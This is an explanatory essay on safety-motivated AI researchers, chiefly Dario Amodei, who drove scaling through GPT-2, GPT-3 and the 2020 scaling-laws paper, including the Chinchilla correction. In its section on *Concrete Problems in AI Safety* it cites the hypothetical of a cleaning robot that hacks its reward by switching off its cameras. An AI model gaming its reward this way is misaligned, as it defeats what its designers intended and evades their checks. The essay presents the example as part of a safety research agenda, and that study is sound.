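# Safety-motivated researchers who drove AI scaling and capabilities

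## Who counts as a case, and what the early safety researchers set out to do

Several of the people who did most to make artificial intelligence more capable took up their work because they thought advanced AI could do serious harm. Dario Amodei is the best-known example. In July 2017 he told Robert Wiblin, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), that he worked mainly on safety. His employer, OpenAI, was then a non-profit laboratory of about 55 people, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third researcher about to join. That November the host of TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) introduced Amodei as the team lead for safety research. By the time he left OpenAI at the end of 2020, he was vice president of research and had led the efforts to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, as well as several long-term safety teams,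 according to the biography on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei* page. When OpenAI (2020) announced his departure, it described GPT-3 as the most powerful language model to date.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, which are neural networks (programs with a very large number of adjustable values) that learn to predict text. A model that predicts text well can also answer questions and carry out tasks. Most of the learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage, when the network is trained on a huge body of text. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model.

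Two more terms, capabilities and alignment, name goals that conflict in these careers. Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and the word also covers the research that extends them. Alignment is the research problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. That definition doesn't specify which people. Reboot quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who takes them to be whoever builds the system, and points out that the builders are private companies. The two goals also overlap, because a system that does what its user wants is both less dangerous and easier to sell.

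### A small field and its plan

Around 2010, most of the people who worried about advanced AI were outside mainstream AI research. They gathered around the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky was the leading figure, around Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and on the web forum LessWrong. They focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as a human at most kinds of mental work, and whatever might come after it. Working AI researchers mostly kept their distance. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, a podcast for the Future of Life Institute, described watching four White House symposia on AI that summer at which speakers kept insisting that only short-term issues deserved discussion. Amodei had the impression that many in machine learning took "AI safety" to mean a fear of malevolent machines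 rising up against their makers.

The worried minority thought it should pursue what Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon named differential intellectual progress, usually shortened to differential progress. LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress* quotes them as defining it as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Applied to AI, the plan was for safety work to outpace capabilities work, so that the first superhuman systems would be safe.

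The standard is relative, so work that speeds up both safety and capabilities can pass if safety gains more. But nobody had a unit for measuring either gain, and estimating the effect of one's own work means guessing what everyone else would have done without it. Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened?* that this looseness did real damage. In his view, the future might go in so many ways that a motivated person can nearly always find one in which the work they already want to do helps.

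Ngo also doubts that the plan guided everyone who nominally held it. MIRI's researchers were mostly trying to get less confused about what intelligence and goals are, and paid little attention to the marginal effect of each paper. Ngo says the criterion began to matter only when effective altruism, a movement whose members choose projects by their estimated consequences, became influential in the field. Ngo is a participant and a severe critic of how things turned out, so his judgements of other people's motives need more caution than his dates and job histories.

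Christiano did much to change the field's methods. He had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and was doing substantial alignment research by 2013. Over the next few years he developed the idea of "prosaic AGI", that people might build general intelligence by extending known techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how minds work. If so, safety researchers could start working on existing neural networks instead of waiting for new science. Christiano was arguing against people who thought nobody could do useful safety work before knowing what powerful AI would look like, and against others who thought a system built by extending known techniques would probably be impossible to align. Ngo observes that each of these positions can serve as a reason to build advanced AI oneself, either to find out what it looks like or to get there first with a better design. Christiano's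 approach was perhaps meant to avoid both, but it put safety researchers to work on the same systems as everyone else.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) brought this approach to a wide audience in machine learning. It listed research problems about accidents, meaning cases where a system did something harmful that its designer had not intended. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI.

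Amodei came to AI safety from engineering. He was a lead author of Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that came close to human performance on many tasks, as OpenAI noted in *Team update August* when it welcomed him to the laboratory. In an interview with the risk researcher Seth Baum on Conn's podcast, he said that rapid advances in neural networks had drawn him to AI, and that he began to worry later, when he saw how such systems fail. For example, a recogniser that handled American speakers almost perfectly would do terribly on other accents. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted problems he could act on. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, made the same complaint in public, writing that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative.

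The authors illustrated their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker than going round.
- Reward hacking: the designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own cameras.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot stop to ask a person about every object it finds.
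- Safe exploration: trying out new mopping techniques is fine, and trying a wet mop on an electrical socket is not.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects are one example of the problems they studied. An obvious remedy is to penalise a robot for changing its surroundings. In the crudest version, the penalty is the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the world's present state, s_i, and its initial state, s_0. Amodei and colleagues point out that this would give the robot a reason to prevent all change, including change caused by people. A better rule compares the future under the robot's plan with the future in which it had done nothing. That also fails in some cases, because doing nothing is not always safe, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly goes limp. Researchers could test such problems on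 small systems, and Amodei and colleagues expected them to matter more as systems grew stronger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which counts 170 papers in the survey behind the list, later matched three of the five problems to real deployments to look for what the categories had missed.

This approach linked safety and usefulness from the start. On Conn's podcast, Amodei explained to Baum that a robot that checked with its owner about every object would be safe but commercially worthless. Solving scalable oversight would therefore remove a hazard and make the robot worth buying. Amodei and his coauthors wrote that anticipating such problems would help the field build more useful systems. When Wiblin asked whether safety work might delay something valuable, Amodei replied that he was not trying to slow AI down, and that if anything his work "maybe" sped it up, probably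 to a minor degree. Someone applying differential progress strictly would have had to ask how large that speed-up was. Some of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI looked at the early results and saw ordinary machine learning with no clear link to AGI. He allowed that they could turn out to be right and said he would be content with that.

The six authors' later careers diverged. Amodei went on to work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Schulman, by Ngo's account, worked mainly on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) and by 2021 was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet and the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. He also continued to work on safety, and that year he and Steinhardt co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which set out a new research agenda, partly in response to the hazards of large models. Schulman later led alignment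 at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in 2024 and then moved to the start-up Thinking Machines, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Christiano worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, and he and Ngo disagree about how much that work contributed to ChatGPT. After a period in government, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee. Olah led a team at Anthropic that studies the inner workings of neural networks.

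### Three tests for a case

A career that contains both safety work and capability work is not yet an instance of the pattern. Three conditions seem necessary.

1. There is evidence from before the capability work that the person entered or funded AI work in order to reduce the risk of serious harm. The timing matters because people who have built something powerful have good reason to remember their motives as cautious ones.
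2. The person made a central contribution to capabilities, by leading a project or originating a method that others built on. One name among dozens on a paper is not enough.
3. Something connects the motive to the contribution, such as an explanation that the person gave at the time or a colleague's account of how the project began. Otherwise the two may simply have sat side by side in one working life.

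Amodei meets all three, though the first needs a qualification. He came into AI out of curiosity about intelligence and excitement about neural networks, not fear. His safety motive dates from his move to OpenAI in July 2016, which he explained to Wiblin partly by saying that it was a good place to think about safety alongside current research. That was well before OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019. He connected safety to language models that year when he told the journalist Karen Hao, in a remark Ngo quotes, that he wanted a model strong enough for people to have "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences" with it. The remark is good evidence that Amodei gave this reason, but weaker evidence that it motivated him.

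Jared Kaplan is a doubtful case. Kaplan meets the second condition as first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size, data or compute grows. The evidence of an earlier safety motive is very thin. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thanked twenty people, including Kaplan, in one sentence for helpful discussions and comments. Some of them worked on AI risk, but others, such as Jeff Dean of Google, were prominent builders of AI systems with no particular connection to the safety movement. The acknowledgement shows that Kaplan talked to Amodei's group, but not why Kaplan later studied scaling. The scaling-laws paper can still be included because Amodei was one of its authors.

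Alec Radford does not count as a case. Ngo describes GPT-1 as mainly the project of Radford and Ilya Sutskever, and it is hard to think of a more central contribution. But Ngo, who spends most of the essay looking for safety rationales behind capability work, offers none for Radford. Radford may well have cared about the risks, but the first condition depends on what someone put on record beforehand, so a guess about private feelings cannot meet it.

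### Drift, strategy and change of mind

People may come to meet all three conditions in quite different ways. One is role drift, a gradual change in what a person's work mainly accomplishes while its stated purpose stays the same. WebGPT looks something like this. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as an alignment project because a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers with safety motives joined on that basis. The project produced much of the groundwork for ChatGPT.

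Someone who follows a deliberate strategy of building first has not drifted, because they intended the capability gain from the outset. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that OpenAI's general idea was that one has to be at the forefront of AI to work on safety, and that a laboratory at the forefront is better placed to make the final system safe. One can dispute the strategy, but it is fair to judge those who hold it by whether the promised safety gains arrived.

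A change of belief is a separate category, in which a person comes to think that the danger is smaller than they once thought, or that faster progress is good in itself, and stops giving safety as the reason for their work. These cases are the easiest to recognise if the person announces the change.

It is much harder for an outsider to tell drift from strategy. The best evidence is a plan written down before the results came in, and few people write one. Ngo would also consider rationalisation, and suspects there is a good deal of it. That may be impossible to confirm or rule out for any one person, since someone with a sincere strategy and someone fooling themselves would leave the same memos and interviews.

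### What a selection of cases cannot tell

Assembling cases this way selects people by outcome, so it cannot establish how often safety researchers end up driving capabilities. Measuring that also requires a count of those who did not. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an estimate of about 300 full-time technical safety researchers, compared with 30,000 people at a single machine-learning conference in 2021. Ten cases among 300 people would be about 3 percent. The share would presumably be higher among those who worked inside the leading laboratories, and lower if the count included everyone who had ever worked in the field. People who held back, by declining a project or not publishing a result, tend to leave little record of it.

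*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* provides a slightly better sample, because its author list was fixed in 2016, before anyone knew what its six authors would go on to do. At least two of them, Amodei and Schulman, went on to major capability work. But six unusually well-connected researchers are too few and too unrepresentative to estimate a rate for the rest of the field.

The share of safety researchers who became capability leaders is also easy to confuse with the share of capability leaders who came from safety research. The first could be tiny even if the second were large.

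## Dario Amodei and the building of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Amodei believed in making neural networks bigger before he worked on making them safe. After training in physics and biophysics, he joined Andrew Ng's speech-recognition group at Baidu, the Chinese search company, around 2014. The group had plenty of data and chips, and its only task was to build the best speech recogniser it could. Amodei was new to the field and tried the simplest things. As he told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), he added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, and it improved in very regular ways. At first he thought this was peculiar to speech. Then, just before OpenAI started, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei concluded that the pattern was general, and says he later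 saw it again in OpenAI's work on robotics and the video game Dota.

Amodei says in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) that he spent a year at Google Brain after Baidu and then about five years at OpenAI. He joined OpenAI in July 2016, led the safety team, and was research director by February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. He became vice president of research while OpenAI was preparing GPT-3. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, dates his departure to December 2020.

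### The "big blob of compute" memo

At OpenAI, Amodei wrote up his view of scale in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He never published it, so outsiders depend on what he and others have said about it since. He gave the fullest description in February 2026, to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The memo argued that clever new methods matter very little and that only a few things matter a great deal. He thinks he listed seven:

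- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that a model can go on getting better at without limit, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
- two items about numerical stability, meaning that the calculations inside a very large network must not blow up or die away.

Amodei meant the memo's argument to cover language models as well as the other work OpenAI and its rivals were doing at the time, on robotics and on programs that learned to play games.

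Amodei dates the memo to 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI didn't publish GPT-1 until June 2018. He may have been thinking of the period when his colleagues were still building it. Ngo's *What just happened?* dates the memo to around 2018. Either way, Amodei had a theory of how to make AI more capable at about the time he was telling Wiblin that he worked mainly on safety.

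Amodei told Patel that when he first saw language models improve with scale, in 2019, he thought there was about a 50 percent chance that scaling would lead to something like a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for very powerful AI. Most researchers thought this far less likely. His forecast has held up well on the direction of progress but less well on timing. According to Ngo, Amodei expected AGI to have arrived by now.

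By Amodei's account, the memo was about what makes AI systems capable, not about safety, so it does not explain his safety reasons for acting on it.

### Three models

GPT-1, Radford and Sutskever's project, had 117 million parameters (the adjustable values in a network) and was trained on a collection of novels. Amodei was impressed by how little extra training it then needed to take on other tasks. He told Patel in 2023 that a good text predictor seemed to be "halfway to everywhere". For example, to predict the next word of a story in which Chuck removes an object while Mary is out of the room, a model has to infer what Mary believes. Predicting the next word therefore always left more to learn, which was the property the memo called for.

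Radford and Amodei then began working together. Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, reports that Radford assembled a larger and more varied set of text while Amodei and other safety researchers trained increasingly large models. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was GPT-2. It learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the breadth of this text mattered as much as the model's size. Amodei recalls that getting better at the narrow range of fiction used to train GPT-1 had not carried over well to other kinds of text, and that general ability began to appear only with a broad sample of the internet.

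GPT-2 also showed early signs of few-shot learning. Engineers who wanted a model to translate would ordinarily train it further on thousands of translated sentences, which changes its parameters. In few-shot learning, the user puts a few worked examples in the model's input, and the model continues the pattern with its parameters unchanged. Amodei told Midha about a test in which researchers gave GPT-2 five English sentences with their French translations, then a sixth in English, and it produced French. The French was terrible, hardly better than looking up each word in a dictionary. Some people considered GPT-2 a bad translation program, but Amodei focused on the fact that it had picked up the task from five examples, and he saw no reason for the improvement to stop.

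GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and 29 colleagues described it in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, with Amodei listed last. They reported that it was ten times larger than any earlier language model of its type. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64 percent correctly with no examples and 71 percent with examples in the prompt. A competing system that was trained for such questions and could look up documents scored 68 percent. GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly about 80 percent of the time, while a version with 13 billion parameters managed less than 10 percent. In another test, people who judged whether a human or GPT-3 had written short news articles were right 52 percent of the time, close to chance. GPT-3 still failed at some seemingly easy tasks, such as judging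 whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, where it did no better than chance.

The arithmetic result impressed Amodei. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he pointed out that average error falls smoothly as models grow, yet a particular skill can appear quite suddenly. Another surprise was that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs. He told Midha that at most 1 percent of the training text was Python and that nobody had tried to select it, so he expected large gains once somebody did.

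### Ten thousand chips

According to Hao, the size of GPT-3 was Amodei's choice. In April 2019, a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, who was resisting a Microsoft investment in OpenAI. The demonstration won him over enough for the deal to go through, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft was also about to supply OpenAI with a supercomputer containing 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, then the most powerful available for training neural networks. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train a single language model.

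Hao writes that researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that his plan would work. Others argued for smaller steps, which they thought would be more measured, more scientific and easier to predict. Amodei would not give way, and OpenAI's leaders backed him for their own reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scale, Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Sam Altman wanted the boldest bet available. Brown and colleagues wrote that they trained on "part of" a Microsoft cluster, so the final run may have used fewer than 10,000 chips.

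Hao reports that people inside OpenAI were already objecting to moving fast before GPT-3 existed. But in her account, they were worried about the quality of the engineering and science, and it isn't clear how many were also worried about danger.

### The reasons Amodei and his colleagues gave

The best-documented safety reason concerns human feedback. In 2017, Amodei, Christiano and others trained simulated agents by asking people which of two attempts they preferred, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Amodei told Hao in 2019 that they wanted to apply it to human values, and for that they needed a system that could discuss values. Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later told Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine*, that the team struggled to get language models to follow instructions and so decided to make the models stronger.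 In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company released in December 2024, one founder called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up".

"The whole reason" is surely too strong. Hao reports that after GPT-2 Amodei came to see bigger language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI, a reason that a researcher with no interest in safety could share. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* attributes the decision to train GPT-3 partly to the scaling laws, which had shown that larger models would be predictably better. The need for human feedback also explains GPT-2 better than GPT-3. It explains why safety researchers wanted a more capable model, but not why they needed one a hundred times larger in a single jump. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to follow instructions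 to those of the original GPT-3, but nobody could have relied on that result in 2019.

In the same conversation, Anthropic's founders gave two further reasons. One recalled a fear that powerful AI might not understand human values, or even be able to communicate with people. A system that had learned from human writing would at least have absorbed much of what people take for granted. Another said that Amodei's safety team worked on scaling because forecasts of AI progress would help others take the risks seriously. By then the founders ran a company built on large language models, which gave them good reason to remember scaling and safety as a single project. Amodei's remark to Hao is better evidence because he made it before GPT-3.

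The argument for having a lead appears mainly in Hao's reporting on 2019. OpenAI had just warned that people could misuse GPT-2, and a larger model would presumably be more dangerous. Amodei therefore argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, so that it would have time to make the model safe before less careful competitors had anything like it. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China, but Ngo gives no source.

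There is less direct evidence that Amodei scaled because he thought the technology was coming anyway. In 2019 he told Hao that nobody knew what AGI would look like or when it would arrive, so OpenAI looked for existing systems that posed some of the same difficulties and tried to handle those well. Hao comments that this makes sense only if AGI is inevitable, and that OpenAI justified itself on that assumption for years afterward. Her reading seems fair, but "inevitable" is her word. The lead-time argument does depend on a similar belief, since a lead is worth little if nobody else is going to build the technology. A later section discusses whether anyone else was going to.

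By 2022 Amodei was making the case in a more relaxed way. He told the Future of Life Institute that large models were a bit like a computing cluster or an office, something an organisation needs whatever its aims, and that what mattered was what people built on top of them. This comparison plays down the effect of the model itself, because GPT-3, unlike a computing cluster, prompted rival laboratories to change their research plans.

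### Disagreement among the safety staff

Irving supported scaling. In his internal OpenAI paper, *Language Is Enough*, he argued that text contains much of what people have learned from living in the world, so a model could get very far without a body or a simulated environment.

Accounts of Christiano's position conflict. Mallaby writes that Amodei, Irving and Christiano all favoured aggressive scaling. Ngo reports that Christiano told him he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that he opposed the strategy internally. Ngo has looked for public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years there and found only an endorsement of its safety team. Christiano is the best witness to his own opinion, but he gave this account years later, after the strategy had become controversial. If this account is right, at least one senior member of the safety team disagreed with the strategy.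 Outsiders had no way of knowing this and could reasonably have assumed that a respected alignment researcher working at OpenAI approved.

### How rivals responded

OpenAI announced a commercial service based on GPT-3 in June 2020, about two weeks after the paper appeared. Hao writes that researchers elsewhere reacted strongly, while executives had little reaction.

- At Google, Jeff Dean, the head of research, urged his division to pool its scattered computing power and train one giant model. By Hao's account, Google's leaders did not take this up until ChatGPT alarmed them at the end of 2022.
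- DeepMind gave more resources to language models. Irving had moved there in October 2019 and was already arguing for them.
- At Facebook, now Meta, researchers asked for the means to build something similar. Management wasn't interested, and the researchers scraped together what computing power they could. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, thought that pure scaling would soon show its limits.
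- In China, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large language models to their existing research without giving up other projects for them.

Hao concludes that GPT-3 greatly accelerated a trend towards larger models, and that the rush of money came only after ChatGPT. The second claim needs some qualification. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that DeepMind and Google had models comparable to GPT-3, that he thought there were others in China, South Korea and Israel, and that "everyone has one nowadays". The following month Google published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. Rivals were therefore willing to spend enough to match and surpass GPT-3 before ChatGPT, though they may not yet have reorganised themselves around language models.

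### What became of the lead

Wanting a lead over competitors would explain why Amodei preferred one enormous jump to several moderate ones. Competitors could afford to match a small step almost at once, but to match a hundredfold increase they would first have to find more money and chips. In the meantime, OpenAI could study its model privately.

OpenAI's lead in model size was short. DeepMind's documentation dates Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, though DeepMind didn't announce it for another year. Huawei presented a 200-billion-parameter model in April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3, but had trained it on much less text. OpenAI's lead in products lasted longer, until early 2023, when rivals hurried to respond to its release of ChatGPT.

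OpenAI did not use its lead in the way Amodei had proposed. It began offering GPT-3 to customers almost immediately. This was more cautious than publishing the model, because the company kept the parameters to itself and could cut off users who misused the service. But preparation for misuse seems to have started late. One of Anthropic's founders remembered a colleague asking, after they had finished GPT-3 and towards the end of their time at OpenAI, whether anyone had heard of "trust and safety", the industry's usual term for preventing abuse of a product. The main safety purpose of the whole effort was training with human feedback. OpenAI tested models trained this way, called InstructGPT, with customers for more than a year and made them the default in January 2022. By then several other laboratories had models of GPT-3's size.

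Publishing also worked against the lead. Brown and colleagues told every competitor that a very large text predictor could learn tasks from a few examples, and roughly how to build one. A laboratory that wanted to stay ahead for the sake of safety had good reason not to publish this. Respectable arguments support openness in science, but they are hard to reconcile with the argument for keeping a lead.

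Amodei did not control OpenAI. He could persuade its leaders to build the model, and they had their own reasons to agree, but any plan to hold it back depended on whoever decided when to release it. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group within OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that scaling would continue to work and that scaling alone would not give a model good values. Members of that group left about seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The model stayed with OpenAI, so they had to train a new one before they could continue the safety research they had wanted a large model for.

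## The scaling-laws paper

Four months before the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI published the measurements behind its confidence in large models. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers, the type of network used in the GPT series, at many sizes. Error fell along simple curves as model size, training text and compute grew. Researchers could fit those curves to cheap models and estimate, before paying to train an expensive one, how well it would predict text. Four of the ten authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

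### What the team varied and measured

The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, about the size of GPT-2. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This text came from an enlarged version of GPT-2's collection of web pages, about 20 million documents. The team also varied the shape of the network, the length of the passages it processed and the batch size, which is how much text is used for each adjustment of the model's parameters. A typical run made 250,000 adjustments, each based on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens.

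They measured the cross-entropy loss, L, on text the model had not seen in training. At each point in the text, a model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and L is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10 percent would have a loss of 2.30, which would fall to 1.61 if the probability were 20 percent.

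For a given number of parameters, the network's shape made little difference. A wide model with six layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer model shaped like GPT-2. The type of network did matter. LSTMs, an older design, matched Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Models trained on web pages improved on books and Wikipedia at nearly the same rate as on web pages, with a roughly constant gap in loss.

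### The three laws

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to each of three quantities, for cases where the other two were not holding the model back.

- **Parameters:** L = (N_c / N)^0.076. N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13. The law assumes ample text and training continued until the model stops improving.
- **Data:** L = (D_c / D)^0.095. D is the number of tokens in the training text and D_c is about 5.4 × 10^13. Here the model is large, and training stops when the loss on unseen text no longer falls.
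- **Compute:** L = (C_c / C)^0.050. C is the least compute that can reach a given loss, with the best choice of model size, and C_c is about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations a second.

The constants depend on how one splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how much the loss falls with each increase in scale. Whatever the value of N_c, making a model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a fall of about 16 percent. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a fall of about 11 percent.

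| Quantity | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold increase on loss | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% lower | about 9,000-fold |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% lower | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% lower | about a million-fold |

These returns diminish steeply but steadily. The compute law held across eight orders of magnitude and the parameter law across six, and the team saw no sign of the curves bending at the upper end.

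Because of this steadiness, such a formula can justify spending on a model that doesn't exist yet. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a laboratory can train a series of small models, draw the line and extend it. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, and 1.60 for one with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. That means the typical probability given to the right token would roughly double, from 10 to 20 percent. The real GPT-3 learned from a different mix of text and stopped training well before its gains ran out, so this isn't a forecast of its actual loss. But it shows how someone proposing a model a hundred times larger could use the law to estimate the improvement, instead of only appealing to past experience.

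The extrapolation was still risky, because GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than any model in the study. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that the curves must flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

They also fitted a formula to the course of a single training run:

L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

S is the number of adjustments, corrected for batch size, and S_c is about 2,100. The first term is the loss that a model of that size would eventually reach, and the second shrinks as training continues. An engineer could therefore use the early part of an expensive run to estimate roughly what its final loss would be.

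### How to spend a compute budget

Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Total compute is therefore about 6 × N × D, where D now counts the tokens processed in training. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to train a larger model. They estimated that the best model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the best amount of training data D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should therefore make the model about five times larger and give it about twice as much text. Larger models learned more from each token, so training a very large model and stopping early was more efficient than training a small one until it stopped improving.

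The number of successive adjustments hardly needed to grow, rising only as C^0.03, so a laboratory could process most of the additional text in larger batches, with more chips working in parallel, instead of waiting longer for the result. This was encouraging for an organisation about to receive 10,000 chips.

The paper's own exponents show that the recommendation could not hold indefinitely. If the amount of text (D) grows with compute (C) as C^0.27, then under the data law the loss can fall no faster than C^−0.026 (0.27 × 0.095 is about 0.026), whereas the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.050. At some budget, the recommended amount of text becomes too small to reach the predicted loss.

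OpenAI roughly followed this advice when it trained GPT-3. According to *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forum post that tried to forecast how larger models would perform, all eight sizes of GPT-3 were trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest therefore had fewer than two training tokens per parameter.

### The Chinchilla correction

In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data. The exponent for model size was 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. Model size and training data should therefore grow about equally, each by about 3.2 times when compute increases tenfold.

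DeepMind tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher. Because it was smaller, it also took less compute to run. The new rule spread quickly. In a 2023 discussion with Midha, Amodei used it instead of the one he had helped to publish, saying that multiplying compute by n means multiplying both data and model size by the square root of n.

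Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Engineers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for all their runs, so a model judged partway through looked worse than one whose schedule had been set to end at that point. This would have made it hard to fairly assess short runs, which use less data.

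Later work found other causes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the gap to the way Kaplan's team counted parameters, combined with the small size of their models. The team left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without it. The table is a small share of a large model's parameters but can be more than half of a small model's.

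Two of the model shapes in Kaplan's study illustrate the effect. A model with two layers and a width of 128 has about 0.39 million parameters by Kaplan's count, which leaves out the 6.4 million in its embedding table. The model shaped like GPT-2 has 1.47 billion by the same count and only 80 million in its table. From the first model to the second, Kaplan's count grows 3,750-fold, but the full number of parameters grows about 230-fold. If DeepMind's rule is correct, the text also grows 230-fold, so compute on Kaplan's count grows about 860,000-fold. Since 3,750 is 860,000 to the power of 0.60, leaving out the embedding table raises the exponent from 0.50 to 0.60, almost halfway to 0.73.

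Another 2024 paper, *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then brought it into close agreement with DeepMind's in three steps. The first was to count the computation in the network's final layer, the second was to shorten the warm-up period at the start of training, which had been too long for small models, and the third was to tune the training settings separately for each model size. The paper also found that the learning-rate schedule Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed was not essential. The two explanations overlap, since both involve factors that have a large effect in small models and almost none in large ones.

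None of this undermined the basic finding that loss falls predictably with scale. Kaplan's team had the wrong recipe for using it.

### What the authors wanted

Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project", according to the paper's statement of contributions. The other authors built the software, assembled the text or ran the comparisons with LSTMs. The introduction presents language as a natural domain for studying AI and raises the question of what a model's performance depends on, but doesn't mention safety.

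Amodei was already on record as concerned about safety, but he had believed in scale for longer, and either could have led him to this project. His 2019 comments to Hao do not explain why he wanted an exact formula for loss.

Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* thanks him, but the most direct evidence of his motives is his own answer in *Building Anthropic*, a 2024 conversation among the founders. Asked why he worked on AI, he said he had got bored after a long time in physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Amodei remembered showing him results until he agreed that the methods were very general. Kaplan was half joking and speaking years later, but his answer is unflattering, and people who misremember their motives usually do so in flattering ways.

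In 2018, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei studied how large a batch can usefully be, and the scaling-laws paper builds on their result. That earlier study shows that McCandlish was interested in how training works, but not whether he was also motivated by worry about AI.

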